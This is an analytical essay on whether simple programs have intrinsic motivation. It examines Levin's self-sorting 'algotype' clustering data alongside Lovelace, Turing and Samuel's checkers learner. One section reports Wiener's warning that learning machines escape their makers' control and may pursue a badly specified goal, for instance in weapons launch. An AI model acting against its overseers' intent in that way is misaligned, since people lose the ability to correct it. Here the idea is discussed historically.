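# Whether simple programs can have intrinsic motivation

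## What it means for a program to do something it was not told to do

Michael Levin, a developmental biologist at Tufts University, holds that very simple computer programs can have intrinsic motivations. Psychologists use the term for a person's drive to do something for its own sake, as when a child takes a clock apart out of curiosity. Levin extends it to things a program does that its algorithm neither prescribes nor forbids. His main example is a row of numbers that sort themselves into order. During the sorting, numbers that follow the same sorting rule gather side by side for a time, although the code contains no instruction to gather. The usual reply is that a machine does only what its programmer told it to do, and that a side effect is a poor candidate for a motive.

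Much of this disagreement is about what counts as "telling" a program to do something, and the rest is about the word "motivation", which Levin and the psychologists define quite differently.

### How Levin's claim developed

The experiments preceded the talk of motivation. In *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024) used sorting programs that computer science students learn to model how the cells of an embryo arrange themselves into a body. In an ordinary sorting program, one central routine moves all the numbers. Zhang and colleagues removed that routine and let each number, which they call a cell, apply a sorting rule from its own position in the row.

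They describe the results in terms of explicit and emergent goals. An explicit goal is one that an engineer (or evolution) builds into a system, such as sorted order here. An emergent goal arises when the system runs, without having been built in, and they classify the gathering as one of these. They deliberately use "goal" in a minimal sense taken from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, to mean a state that a system tends to reach despite obstacles. Nothing in the system needs to know what the goal is. A heater with a thermostat has a goal in this sense, and so, arguably, does a marble in a bowl, which rolls back to the bottom after a push. Since even very simple systems can have goals, it is more informative to know how large a disturbance a system can absorb and how many different routes it can take to the same end.

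Levin put more emphasis on the word "motivation" in *Intrinsic motivation in evolved, engineered, and hybrid systems*, a talk at the Oxford Robotics Institute that the Levin Lab lists under 18 September 2025. He defined motivations as "large-scale causes of behavior", then went through the places where computer scientists usually look for them: a designed algorithm, a reward the system learned from, an evolutionary procedure that selected for some measure of fitness, and the physics of the system's body.

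His clearest example of a motivation with none of these sources was biological. Anthrobots are small moving clusters that form when researchers take cells from the lining of an adult human windpipe and let them grow freely in a dish. When Levin's group put anthrobots on a layer of neurons with a scratch through it, the clusters settled in the scratch and the neurons began to knit together beneath them. Levin called this an intrinsic motivation because nobody had designed, trained or engineered the anthrobots to do it, and evolution could not have selected them for it, since no anthrobots had existed before. This criterion depends on where the behavior came from. In the same talk, he described the sorting numbers more loosely, calling their gathering one of the program's "side quests", a video game term for optional errands that a player can do on the way to the main objective.

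Levin argued on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the researchers force the numbers to sort, and that the clustering is an intrinsic motivation, something the researchers had not asked for, expected or ruled out. He compared the numbers to a child who sits in mathematics class all day and so never gets to show what else might interest him. He added that developers force language models to produce text, so if the models also have intrinsic motivations, the text may be the wrong place to look for them.

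Levin added that the program breaks no rules. Anyone can trace the code and see exactly why the clustering occurs. He wants to single out behaviour that is "neither prescribed nor forbidden by the algorithm". Whether such behaviour exists depends on how much an algorithm determines in advance.

### What the specification leaves open and the code closes

An algorithm is a finite list of exact steps that turns an input, here a jumbled row of numbers, into an output. A specification defines what the output has to be. For sorting, the output must contain the same numbers as the input, and no number can be smaller than the one before it. A program is deterministic if each of its states has only one possible next state, so the same start always gives the same run.

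The specification of sorting covers only the final order, so two programs can meet it through different steps. Given the row 3 2 1, bubble sort repeatedly goes along the row and swaps any two neighbours that are in the wrong order, producing 2 3 1, then 2 1 3, then 1 2 3. Selection sort finds the smallest number and swaps it with the one in first place, which produces 1 2 3 in a single swap.

If numbers repeat, the specification does not fully determine even the final arrangement. In one version of their experiment, Zhang and colleagues used a hundred cells, with ten copies of each value from 1 to 10. The ten cells that share a value can be in any order among themselves, so (10!)¹⁰, or about 4 × 10⁶⁵, final arrangements of the individual cells satisfy the specification.

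Choosing an algorithm removes most of this freedom, but the self-sorting version keeps a little. Under the bubble rule that Zhang and colleagues gave their cells, a cell moves left if its value is smaller than its left neighbour's and right if its value is larger than its right neighbour's. In the row 3 2 1, every cell has a legal move, and the 2 has two. If the 3 and the 2 swap first, the row goes through 2 3 1 and 2 1 3. If the 2 and the 1 swap first, it goes through 3 1 2 and 1 3 2. The rule allows both paths, so the row's path depends on the schedule, meaning the order in which the cells take turns checking their neighbours.

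Levin stresses that the sorting programs are completely deterministic. Each cell's rule is deterministic, but Zhang and colleagues ran every cell as a separate thread, a strand of a program that takes turns with other strands. On an ordinary computer, the operating system and the programming language's runtime decide which thread goes next, so two runs from the same jumbled row could differ in their middle stages. If the schedule is fixed as well as the code and the input, every run makes the same swaps in the same order.

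A pattern can be absent from a rule and still follow from it, as adding colour to the example shows. If the 3 and the 1 are red and the 2 is blue, the blue cell separates the two reds at the start (3 2 1) and at the end (1 2 3). On both possible paths, the reds are side by side in every row in between. Nothing in the rule refers to colour, but the reds must still come together and then separate.

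The paint in this example doesn't affect how the cells move, because all three follow the same rule. The example therefore doesn't explain why Levin's numbers cluster, since his labels stand for different sorting rules, which do affect movement. It does show that "unprescribed" cannot mean "undetermined". Levin sometimes places the behaviour in a space between chance and necessity, but there is no such space in the run of a deterministic program with a fixed input and schedule. The space he is pointing to is in the specification, which many different runs would satisfy.

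### Determined, stated, intended

"Prescribed" can mean at least three things, and the argument about machines tends to slide between them.

In the widest sense, a program's behaviour is prescribed if the code, the input and any schedule together determine it. Everything a deterministic program does is prescribed in this sense, so the slogan that machines do only what we program them to do is true but rather uninformative. Zhang and colleagues accept this much, writing that there is no magic and that everything that happens is in some way a consequence of the rules. Levin's comparison with human life requires more. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he described the things that people find worth doing as neither forbidden nor determined by the laws of physics. The sorting experiment does not support the second part of this comparison, because the program's rules, run on a given schedule, do determine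 the clustering.

In a narrower sense, a behaviour is prescribed only if the code states it as an instruction, so comparing two neighbours is prescribed but clustering is not. Levin relies on this sense when he points out that a programmer who wanted clustering would have to write many extra steps to observe a neighbour, infer which rule it follows and move accordingly. Taken alone, though, this test has the odd result that sorting is as unprescribed as clustering, because no instruction in the self-sorting version states that the whole row should end up in order. Each cell deals only with its own place, and no step measures how well the sorting is going.

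The sorting differs from the clustering because Zhang and colleagues intended it. They chose the cells' rules to produce sorted rows, and clustering played no part in that choice. But a lack of intention is not enough to show that a program did something it was not told to do. A programmer who types "less than" where she meant "greater than" gets a row in descending order. She did not intend that order, but her code specifies it, so nobody would say the program produced it without being told to.

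The useful definition therefore combines the two narrower senses. Behaviour is unprescribed if it results from running the code, but the code does not state it as an instruction and the author did not set it as the task. Whether the behaviour surprises anyone is irrelevant, because expectations can change while the program stays the same. Levin mentions that his group did not expect the clustering, but anyone who runs the code today can expect it.

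Defined this way, unprescribed behaviour is certainly common. Examples include some of what the painted cells do, the number of swaps a particular row needs, and the warmth of the processor. Levin asks for more than complexity or unpredictability, and counts only competencies that a behavioural scientist would recognise from work on animals. His argument rests mostly on that requirement, and whether a behaviour meets it depends a good deal on who is looking and what they are used to seeing.

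### Intrinsic motivation in psychology and in Levin's use

Psychologists use the term differently. *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations* (Ryan and Deci, 2000) defines intrinsic motivation as doing an activity for its inherent satisfactions rather than for a separable consequence. Extrinsic motivation is doing something for a separate outcome, such as pay, praise or avoiding punishment. The idea of intrinsic motivation came from experiments in which animals of many species explored and played without reward. It was a reaction against the two dominant theories of the time, one of which traced all behaviour to rewards and the other to bodily drives such as hunger. *Intrinsic and extrinsic motivation from a self-determination theory perspective* (Ryan and Deci, 2020) keeps the definition and gives play, exploration and curiosity as the standard examples.

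Motivation is intrinsic when someone does an activity for its own sake rather than for a separate outcome. In *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, Oudeyer and Kaplan warn roboticists against confusing this with motivation that comes from inside. They describe a child who does his homework thoroughly. If he does it because he fears his parents will punish him, his motivation is external and extrinsic. If he is convinced that the work will one day get him the job he dreams of, his motivation is internal but still extrinsic, because he is working for a separate outcome. It is intrinsic only if he enjoys the problems themselves. The clustering comes from inside the program, since nothing outside it pushes the cells together, but that alone does not make it intrinsically motivated.

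Oudeyer and Kaplan define intrinsic motivation without referring to enjoyment, which is hard to look for in a program. Following the psychologist Daniel Berlyne, they call an activity intrinsically motivating if its interest depends mainly on comparing pieces of information, whatever the information is about. By this definition, searching for surprising situations of any kind is intrinsically motivating, but searching for food is not. Engineers can turn such comparisons into a reward that the program computes for itself, which is how programs built to be curious work. Recent theory still ties motivation to reward. *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (2026) uses an intrinsic reward to account for behaviour that external reward seems not to explain, such as the motor babbling of newborns.

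A system passes Levin's test of origin if it was not designed, trained or selected for the behaviour. This test is independent of the psychological sense of intrinsic motivation and can give the opposite answer. Ryan and Deci note that play and exploration have clear adaptive benefits, but that animals do not engage in them for those benefits. If evolution favoured curious infants, a child's curiosity fails Levin's test even though it is intrinsic motivation in the psychological sense. A robot with a built-in reward for surprise also fails, because someone designed the reward. The clustering numbers pass, though nothing suggests that they find clustering satisfying.

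The methods are more closely alike. Ryan and Deci describe a "free choice" experiment, in which participants work on a task, sometimes for a reward, and then hear that they need not continue. The experimenter leaves them alone with the task and some distractions, and measures their intrinsic motivation by how long they keep working on it. Levin describes the repeated numbers similarly, as a way to reduce the pressure to sort and see how far the cells cluster when correct order no longer pulls them apart. The parallel is fair up to a point, but the participants could stop the task and do something else, such as read a magazine, while the cells keep applying the same rules as before.

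Levin defines motivations as large-scale causes of behaviour, so clustering must also cause something to count as one. But in the sorting program, clustering seems to be an effect of the swaps, since each swap follows from a comparison of two values, regardless of how clustered the row is at that moment. Levin would probably answer that the same complaint applies to people, whose every act also has a complete chemical description, and that experimenters should choose the vocabulary that helps them predict and control the system. That standard is reasonable, but whether a vocabulary meets it has to be shown in each case.

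Levin thinks such behaviour ultimately comes from a non-physical space of patterns, but one can accept that the clustering was not prescribed without accepting his explanation.

When a behaviour is proposed as a program's own motivation, it helps to ask first whether it was prescribed, which a reader can check against the code and the task its author set. A goal, even in the thin sense, also requires the system to keep to the behaviour when something disturbs it, and only an experiment that interferes with the system can show that. The psychological sense adds the hardest question, whether anything in the system values the behaviour. In a person that could be enjoyment, while a program would need something like a stored quantity that changes when the behaviour occurs and steers what the program does next.

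## The checkers program and the claim that machines only follow orders

The view that a machine does only what people order it to do is older than electronic computers. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished building. She warned readers against exaggerating its powers, writing that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

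On her account, people have to supply the operations, but the engine may then produce numbers that nobody has seen before. In the same notes she pointed out that the engine can solve a formula nobody has worked out, as long as people know which operations to go through. One use she had in mind was calculating the motion of the Moon, where astronomers agreed exactly on only 101 of about 295 published coefficients.

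The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) tried several rewordings of Lovelace's remark, and preferred the version in which a machine can never "take us by surprise". He answered that machines often surprised him, mostly because he predicted their behavior hastily and made mistakes. He expected critics to say that the surprise came from a creative mental act of his own and that the machine deserved no credit. He replied that being surprised by a person or a book takes just as much of a creative act. This seems fair, since the critics' objection would also deny novelists credit for surprising their readers.

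Turing attributed the objection to the false assumption that a mind grasps all the consequences of a fact as soon as it learns the fact. Someone can know every rule of chess and have no idea how to open a game. He had also put a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another number within two seconds. Although the program followed fixed rules, he defied anyone to predict its next answer from the earlier ones.

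Still, surprise is a poor substitute for origination. *What got lost in translation*, a critical discussion of Turing's reply, calls his switch from origination to surprise peculiar. A roof tile that lands at someone's feet surprises them, but nobody concludes that the tile originated anything.

Turing addressed Lovelace's point more directly when he discussed machines that learn. He admitted that the idea looks paradoxical, since a machine's rules are supposed to fix how it will react whatever happens to it. He answered that the basic rules stay the same while lesser, temporary rules change, and he compared this to the Constitution of the United States. He added that the machine's teacher would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it. By 1955 Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had a learning program of roughly this kind playing checkers (draughts).

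### How Samuel's program came to outplay him

Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, reported that a computer could learn to play better checkers than the person who had programmed it after 8 or 10 hours of playing time.

No computer could do this by checking every possible game. Samuel estimated that a full search would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of moves, which would take 10²¹ centuries at three choices per billionth of a second. His program therefore looked a few moves ahead, going further when a capture was pending, and gave each position it reached a score:

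score = P + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₁₆f₁₆

P is the piece advantage, the program's lead in pieces, with a king counting as one and a half ordinary men. Each f compares the two sides on another feature of the board, such as freedom to move, and each w is the weight given to that feature.

The program had to allow for the opponent's replies, so it could not just aim for the highest score it found. Suppose move A lets the opponent choose between positions worth +15 and −5 to the program, and move B between +7 and +3. The opponent will presumably pick the lower number each time, so A is worth −5, B is worth +3, and the program plays B. Programmers call this procedure minimax.

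Samuel did not know the right weights, or even which features should count in a player's favour and which against. The only measure of a good position he could train the program with was the score he was trying to improve, so he treated a score based on looking ahead as more reliable than one read straight off the board. After each move, the program compared the score it had given a position with the look-ahead score of the position that followed. If the later score was higher, the earlier one had probably been too low, and the features that had counted in the program's favour needed more weight.

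To keep track of this, the program stored a correlation C for each feature and updated it as follows:

C(new) = C(old) + (s − C(old)) / N

Here s is +1 if the feature's contribution had the same sign as the error and −1 if it had the opposite sign. N rises in steps from 16 to 256, so a single move matters less as evidence builds up. With C at 0.5 and N at 16, a match raises C to about 0.53 and a mismatch lowers it to about 0.41. The feature with the largest correlation received the largest weight, and the program scaled the other weights down by powers of two. When a correlation turned negative, its weight did too. Features that repeatedly ranked last went to the back of a reserve list of 22, and others took their place.

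The program got much of its practice by playing against itself. One copy of the player, Alpha, changed its weights during the game, while another, Beta, kept its weights fixed. If Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's weights for the next game. If Alpha lost three games, the program set Alpha's leading weight to zero, a crude way to move it away from a set of weights that no small change could improve.

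In the first 28 games, Alpha won 16 and lost 12. Its learning was erratic, and at least 20 different features held the top weight at some point. Some fairly good amateurs who played it partway through agreed that it was "tricky but beatable". Samuel then made several changes, including introducing new features more slowly. In the first 28 games of the next series, Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6, although Samuel warned that the two sets of figures were not strictly comparable. Its openings remained weak and unconventional, and it was still far from expert play. In a follow-up paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel reported that a greatly improved version still could not outplay the masters.

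### The part that learning could not change

The program could revise the weights of its 16 features and replace features with others, but it could not alter P, the piece advantage. Samuel wrote that if he reversed the sign of this term, the program would play "give-away" checkers, in which a player tries to lose pieces, and that practice would only make it better at giving them away. The experimenter therefore had to fix the sign, which Samuel described as, in effect, one of the instructions "defining its task".

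A footnote in the same paper explains why the program needed this term. The learning procedure was designed to make earlier scores agree with later ones. A program could achieve perfect agreement by scoring each position by the number of squares on the board, which never changes, but those scores would have nothing to do with playing well. Samuel's fixed term prevented this because the piece count changes during the game.

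Samuel also had to build in a preference for winning sooner. Another version of the program stored positions it had met before, along with their scores. With two kings against one, nearly every position is a win, so every move scored equally well and the program couldn't pick out the moves that led to a quicker win. Samuel fixed this by reducing a score slightly for each step between the scored position and the current one. A near win then scored higher than a distant one, and a program that was behind would delay its defeat. He added that several early attempts at learning had failed because they lacked this "direction sense".

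### Wiener's warning and Samuel's answer

Programs like this worried Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics. In his *Science* article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the popular belief that only what people have put into a machine can come out of it. He argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". One of his main examples was IBM's checkers programs, which could defeat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. He argued that they showed originality in their tactics and in how they weighted their strategy, and so escaped their maker's "completely effective control".

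Whether Samuel controlled the program depends on what one means by control. He could not foresee which features would receive the largest weights, and he could not count on beating the program. But he could stop it, restore an earlier set of weights by hand, or change its settings at any time. Wiener granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but he answered that they may do so only after the machine has finished acting. A checkers game leaves plenty of time to intervene. Wiener was thinking of cases that might not, such as a learning machine that controls the launch of nuclear weapons.

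Wiener's examples of how this could go wrong are mostly stories about wishes. In "The Monkey's Paw", by W. W. Jacobs, a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. A machine trained on war games might win on points at the cost of national survival if the game's rules for victory differ from what the country wants. Wiener concluded that people who hand a task to a machine they cannot interrupt should be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they want.

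In each of these cases, the trouble comes from a purpose that people gave the machine but specified badly, so none of them requires a machine with a purpose of its own. Wiener went further when he compared intelligent machines to slaves. He thought that complete subservience and complete intelligence are incompatible, and recalled clever Greek slaves who must have dominated their Roman masters. The comparison suggests a machine with its own ends, since a slave has ends before anyone gives him orders. But it is an analogy, and the checkers program does little to support it.

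Samuel replied in *Science* on 16 September 1960. He wrote, as quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions it seems to have are "the intentions of the human programmer, as specified in advance", or subsidiary intentions derived from these by rules the programmer specified. He wrote that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

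Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Almost twenty years later, Samuel (1981) drafted comments on a paper from the early 1950s in which Wiener had taken a calmer view, writing that the dangers of machines were those of human stupidity in material form and did not come from an independent will. Samuel observed that computers had since become far more complex, but that Wiener's conclusion was "still valid".

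Samuel and Wiener were closer on where a machine's purposes come from than the tone of their exchange suggests. Samuel's phrase "as specified in advance" is consistent with the monkey's paw story, because people can specify something they do not want. If the piece advantage had been given the wrong sign, an error like the mistyped comparison in the earlier sorting example, the program would have produced the kind of unwanted outcome Wiener described, and Samuel could still have said that the machine had no will.

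### Entailment and authorship

Samuel's reply contains two claims that people usually make together. The first is that a machine does only what its rules entail, and the second is that it has no aims except its author's.

The claim that a program's rules entail its behaviour means that the behaviour is prescribed in the widest of the senses set out earlier, which is true of any deterministic program. It would be just as true of a program that had motives, so it does not show that a program lacks them. If a checkers program picked its moves using a physical source of randomness, its rules would no longer entail those moves, but no one would credit it with a motive for that reason.

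Samuel's choice between magic and mechanical human action shows the same difficulty from the other side. If the fact that actions follow from rules is enough to rule out a will, then people lack one too, provided that physical laws fix what they do. Samuel evidently thought that human action was different. Perhaps it is, but then his argument depends on that difference, and "nothing comes out which has not been put in" adds very little to it.

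The authorship claim is substantive because it could be true of one program and false of another. Some people hold that only living things can have aims, which would settle the question for all programs. Testing the claim on a particular program means asking what the program tends to bring about and whether its author set that as the task.

If Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" include every tendency that results from the programmer's rules, then no program could have an aim that was not its author's, and the authorship claim becomes the entailment claim. The two claims differ only if a subsidiary aim must serve the aim the author set. Freedom to move was a subsidiary aim in this sense, because the program weighted it by how strongly it correlated with a better position later, and Samuel's fixed term anchored what "better" meant.

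By this test, Samuel's program clearly has an authored aim. It pursued winning, the task Samuel had set. He did not choose the final weights, but he built the procedure that found them and judged it by whether the play improved. The best evidence is the give-away case, in which reversing one sign directs all the program's learning toward losing pieces. If the program had acquired its own preference for keeping its pieces, one would expect some trace of it to persist after the reversal, but Samuel expected none.

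Surprise does not count against either claim. Turing said that machines surprised him because he calculated carelessly. This explanation assumes entailment, since it implies that a careful calculation would have given the right answer. Surprise doesn't count against authorship either, because a brilliant move that Samuel did not foresee was still a move towards the win he had asked for. When the program beat him, it showed that it was better than he was at a task he had given it.

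The claim that machines only follow orders no longer describes their discoveries well. An essay in The American Scholar defends Lovelace's view by arguing that a computer cannot think, and that its value is to preserve our thoughts in executable form. That is a good description of the minimax routine, which was Samuel's idea, but it fits the weights less well, because he did not know them until the program produced them. The gap between what programmers supply and what their programs find has since become very large. In May 2026, as The Decoder reported, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. No programmer had supplied the result, but Erdős had posed the problem, so this discovery too answered someone else's question.

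A counterexample to the authorship claim would need to be a program with some tendency that contributes nothing to the task its author set and that persists when something gets in the way. Samuel never asked for his program's unconventional openings, but they were the moves that scored best under the weights it had at the time, and he reported nothing to suggest that it would have kept playing them once the weights changed.

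## Sorting numbers that gather with their own kind

The numbers in the self-sorting rows that Zhang and colleagues built cluster with their own kind. This clustering does nothing to put them in order, so it may be a tendency that serves no task the programmers set. Zhang and colleagues ran the experiment both with all the numbers different and with some repeated. Levin usually describes the version without repeats first, but it provides weaker evidence.

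### Three rules for moving a cell

Each cell follows one of three rules. The bubble rule lets a cell swap with either neighbour if the two are in the wrong order.

A cell with the insertion rule can read the values of all the cells to its left, but it can swap only with its immediate left neighbour. It swaps if the cells to its left are already in order and its own value is smaller than that neighbour's, so sorted order builds up from the left end. In the row 3 2 1, the 1 cannot move at first because the 3 and the 2 are out of order. The 2 swaps with the 3, giving 2 3 1, and then the 1 moves left twice.

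Under the selection rule, each cell has a target position, initially the leftmost place in the row. The cell compares its value with that of the cell in its target position. If its own value is smaller, the two swap, however far apart they are. If the other value is smaller, the cell stays where it is and its target moves one place to the right. In the row 3 2 1, if the 1 acts first, it swaps with the 3 and the row is sorted. If the 2 acts first, it swaps with the 3 (2 3 1), the 1 then swaps with the 2 (1 3 2), and the 2's target has to move one place to the right before the 2 can swap with the 3. Because of such displacements, self-sorting selection needed about 11 times as many swaps as the ordinary version with a central routine.

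In *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?*, a Hacker News post from March 2026, vladiim argues that letting the numbers move themselves makes the experiment a study of interacting agents rather than of the algorithms students learn, and that John Conway's Game of Life showed in 1970 that simple local rules can produce complex patterns. Vladiim credits the point to a podcast critique by Brett Hall, who had discussed the sorting work that month under the heading "Bait and Switch" (Hall (2026), in *Ep 259*, of ToKCast).

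This is right about ordinary bubble sort. One routine moves all the numbers, so they have no rules of their own that could differ, and there was no clustering by rule for decades of work on bubble sort to overlook. But vladiim also thinks it obvious that agents with different rules will separate into groups. That is less convincing, since different rules could equally well leave the two kinds randomly mixed or spread them more evenly than chance would, so someone had to run the program to find out.

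### Mixing the rules in one row

Zhang and colleagues call a cell's rule its algotype. A row with more than one algotype is a chimeric array, named after biological chimeras, which are animals made of cells from different sources. Levin's favourite example is the "frogolottl", an embryo that combines cells from a frog and an axolotl.

For each mix, Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned algotypes to the 100 cells in a jumbled row, and each cell kept its algotype for the whole run. A run ended when Sortedness, the share of cells in the right order relative to the cell before them, had not changed for several steps. They repeated each experiment 100 times, each time from a new random row.

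No cell can read its own algotype or any other cell's. The rules use only values and positions, so a neighbour's algotype can affect a cell only through the neighbour's moves.

All the mixes sorted the row completely. Rows of bubble cells needed 2,449 swaps on average, rows of insertion cells 2,483, and a mixture of the two 2,476. These numbers are expected, because each swap between neighbours in the wrong order corrects exactly one out-of-order pair, and a random row of 100 different numbers contains 2,475 such pairs on average. Selection cells can jump over others, so they needed only 1,096 swaps. Mixing bubble and selection cells took 1,741 swaps, close to halfway between the two pure rows, while mixing insertion and selection cells took 1,535, about 250 fewer than halfway.

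### How strongly the cells cluster

To measure clustering, Zhang and colleagues used an aggregation value, which amounts to:

aggregation = (neighbouring pairs with the same algotype) / (all neighbouring pairs)

In a row of five cells with the algotypes B B S S B, two of the four neighbouring pairs match, so the value is 0.5. Zhang and colleagues also describe the measure more strictly, as the percentage of cells whose neighbours all share their algotype. But that version would start at about 0.25 in a random row with two algotypes, and they report a start of 0.5, so they presumably used the formula above.

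The value rose during the run and then fell back to 0.5, because the final order depends only on the numbers, which are unrelated to the algotypes. The table gives the highest values and, in brackets, how much of the run was complete when they occurred. In the control runs, the cells had two labels, but both stood for the same rule.

| Mix | Peak, all numbers different | Peak in control runs | Difference | Peak, repeated numbers |
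|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble and selection | 0.72 (42%) | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.69 (100%) |
| Bubble and insertion | 0.65 (21%) | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.63 (13%) |
| Selection and insertion | 0.69 (19%) | 0.57 | 0.12 | 0.71 (100%) |
| All three | 0.62 (22%) | – | – | – |

The control runs peaked well above 0.5, even though their labels made no difference to how the cells moved, because a peak records only the highest value in a run. With meaningless labels, the 99 neighbouring pairs behave like 99 coin tosses, and the share that match typically differs from one half by about 0.05. This share drifts up and down as the cells move. If someone shuffled the labels ten times and kept the highest share, it would average about 0.58. With a hundred shuffles, it would average about 0.63. The successive rows of a sorting run are not independent shuffles, since one swap alters at most four neighbouring pairs, but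 over a thousand or more swaps the share can still rise well above one half by chance. Control peaks of 0.57 to 0.65 are about what one would expect.

The peak of 0.72 for bubble and selection should therefore be compared with 0.65 rather than 0.5, which reduces the estimated effect of mixing them from 0.22 to 0.07. For bubble and insertion, the effect shrinks from 0.15 to 0.04.

These differences are still too large to be sampling error. The control peaks had standard deviations of 0.04 to 0.05 between runs, so an average over 100 runs is uncertain by only about 0.005. But if the control peaks follow a bell curve, about one control run in six would reach the average peak for bubble and insertion, so someone watching a single run of that mix could not tell whether the algotypes had any effect. The difference is much clearer for selection and insertion, whose average peak is three standard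 deviations above their control.

All of this assumes that Zhang and colleagues calculated the peaks in the same way for the mixed runs and the control runs, though they don't say so. They could have averaged the highest value from each run, or averaged the 100 curves and taken the highest point of that average. Averaging the curves first removes most of the luck, because chance highs occur at different times in different runs. Their plotted control curve stays near 0.5, so the printed control peaks must come from individual runs. If the 0.72 came from an averaged curve, 0.5 would be the right comparison. That seems unlikely, though, because the caption to the same plot gives the peak of the clustering as 60%. On the averaged curves, the effect is therefore about 0.1, roughly in line with the differences in the table.

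Counting unbroken runs of cells with the same algotype also shows the effect. A random row of 100 cells has about 50 runs, averaging two cells each. At 0.72 there are about 29, averaging three and a half cells, compared with just under three at the control peak of 0.65. In the Thoughtforms Life Podcast's *Karl Friston, Adam Goldstein, and Michael Levin discuss active inference and algorithms*, Goldstein, a co-author of the experiment, said that as the cells cluster, the list of algotypes takes less space to write down, because "five of one, then three of the other" can replace eight separate entries.

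The result for all three algotypes is harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues write that aggregation started at 0.5 in every case, but with three equally common algotypes a neighbour matches only one time in three, so the value should start near 0.33. Starting at 0.5 would require very unequal shares, such as two thirds of the cells with one algotype and a sixth with each of the others. The 0.5 was probably carried over by mistake from the mixes of two. If so, the mix of three may have clustered more strongly than any of the pairs, since even the highest value from a hundred random shuffles would average only about 0.45, well below the reported 0.62. There was no control for this mix, so it is hard to say more.

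### What happened when numbers could repeat

When every number is different, sorting eventually breaks up the clusters. In the version with ten copies of each value, a sorted row can still contain clusters, because equal numbers can go in any order.

Levin said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that clustering increases under these conditions and the row "will cluster as much as you let it". He told Goldstein and Friston much the same on the Thoughtforms Life Podcast.

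The peaks do not support this. Repeating the numbers lowered the peak slightly for bubble and selection (from 0.72 to 0.69) and for bubble and insertion (from 0.65 to 0.63), and raised it slightly for selection and insertion (from 0.69 to 0.71). Repetition mainly changed how long the clustering lasted. In both mixes that included selection cells, aggregation was highest at the end of the run, whereas without repeats it had fallen back to 0.5 by then. Bubble and insertion still peaked early, at 13% of the run.

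Zhang and colleagues give the final values for the two lasting cases as 0.65 and 0.70 in one passage and as 0.69 and 0.71 in the next. They also write that the first pair exceeds the highest values reached with different numbers. This is true for selection and insertion, but for bubble and selection, 0.65 is below the earlier 0.72.

Even so, these final values are the best evidence that the clustering is real. The end of a run is a fixed moment that nobody chose for its high clustering, so the right comparison is the 0.5 expected by chance. The lower figure, 0.65, is still 0.15 above that, about three times the typical deviation of a random row.

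The cells also clustered less than the task allowed. Their aggregation stopped at around 0.7, while a perfectly sorted row with ten copies of each value can reach about 0.90. In such a row, each block of equal numbers would have all its bubble cells together and all its selection cells together, and the blocks would alternate in which kind came first, so that matching cells met at the borders. Each of the ten blocks would then contain only one mismatched pair of neighbors, for a total of 10 pairs out of 99.

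They stopped there because none of the three rules lets two cells with equal values swap. Once the row is in order, the cells stay put, however mixed the algotypes are within each block. To use Levin's comparison, a child let out of mathematics class would presumably go and do the other thing. The cells did not cluster further after they finished sorting, though there was still room for it.

Zhang and colleagues instead take the plateau to suggest that emergent behaviours can "aim for a specific parameter value", such as 0.69, rather than simply maximise clustering. But clustering will end at some value when the sorting stops, whether or not the process was aiming for it. If the row returned to about 0.69 after an experimenter pushed its clustering above or below that level, that would be evidence of an aim.

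### Cells that sort in opposite directions

Zhang and colleagues also gave the two algotypes incompatible tasks. One sorted the numbers into increasing order and the other into decreasing order. The rows started at a Sortedness of about 50%, and none ended up fully sorted in either direction.

When bubble cells sorted downwards and selection cells upwards, Sortedness fell sharply, recovered to about 48%, and then fell again to 42.5%. When bubble cells sorted upwards and insertion cells downwards, it rose steadily to 73.73%. When selection cells sorted downwards and insertion cells upwards, it fell almost steadily to 38.31%. If Sortedness here means increasing order, bubble cells had more influence than either of the other two types, and selection cells had more influence than insertion cells. Zhang and colleagues rank the three rules in the same order.

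The paper describes the final state in one place as a stable point after which nothing changes, and in another as an equilibrium in which individual cells can still move. The rules suggest that cells can keep moving. Suppose the first two cells in a row are a bubble cell with the value 3, which sorts in increasing order, and an insertion cell with the value 5, which sorts in decreasing order. If the order is 3 5, the insertion cell moves left to make it 5 3, and the bubble cell then moves left to restore 3 5. The two can keep swapping places indefinitely without bringing the row closer to either order.

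Aggregation also finished above its starting level in all three of these mixes, although Zhang and colleagues do not give the values. They use the clustering to make a prediction about a flatworm containing stem cells from two species. Each species' cells normally build a differently shaped head, and nobody can yet say what the mixed worm would grow. Zhang and colleagues expect a patchwork of islands, each with the identity of one species, even if the cells have no special molecules for sticking to their own kind. The prediction is testable, but the model gives it fairly weak support, since real cells divide, die and exchange chemical signals, and the islands in the sorting rows were only a few cells long.

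### Repeating and extending the experiment

There seems to be no independent replication that measures the clustering. *Context Completes the Rule* (2025), an online notebook intended to replicate and extend the work, comes closest. It uses rows of 20 numbers and mixes four kinds of behaviour: bubble sorting, sorting backwards, swapping at random and doing nothing. It doesn't calculate an aggregation value, and its code could not show any clustering if it did, because each behaviour is attached to a position in the row and stays there when two numbers swap. In the original experiment, each number carries its algotype with it.

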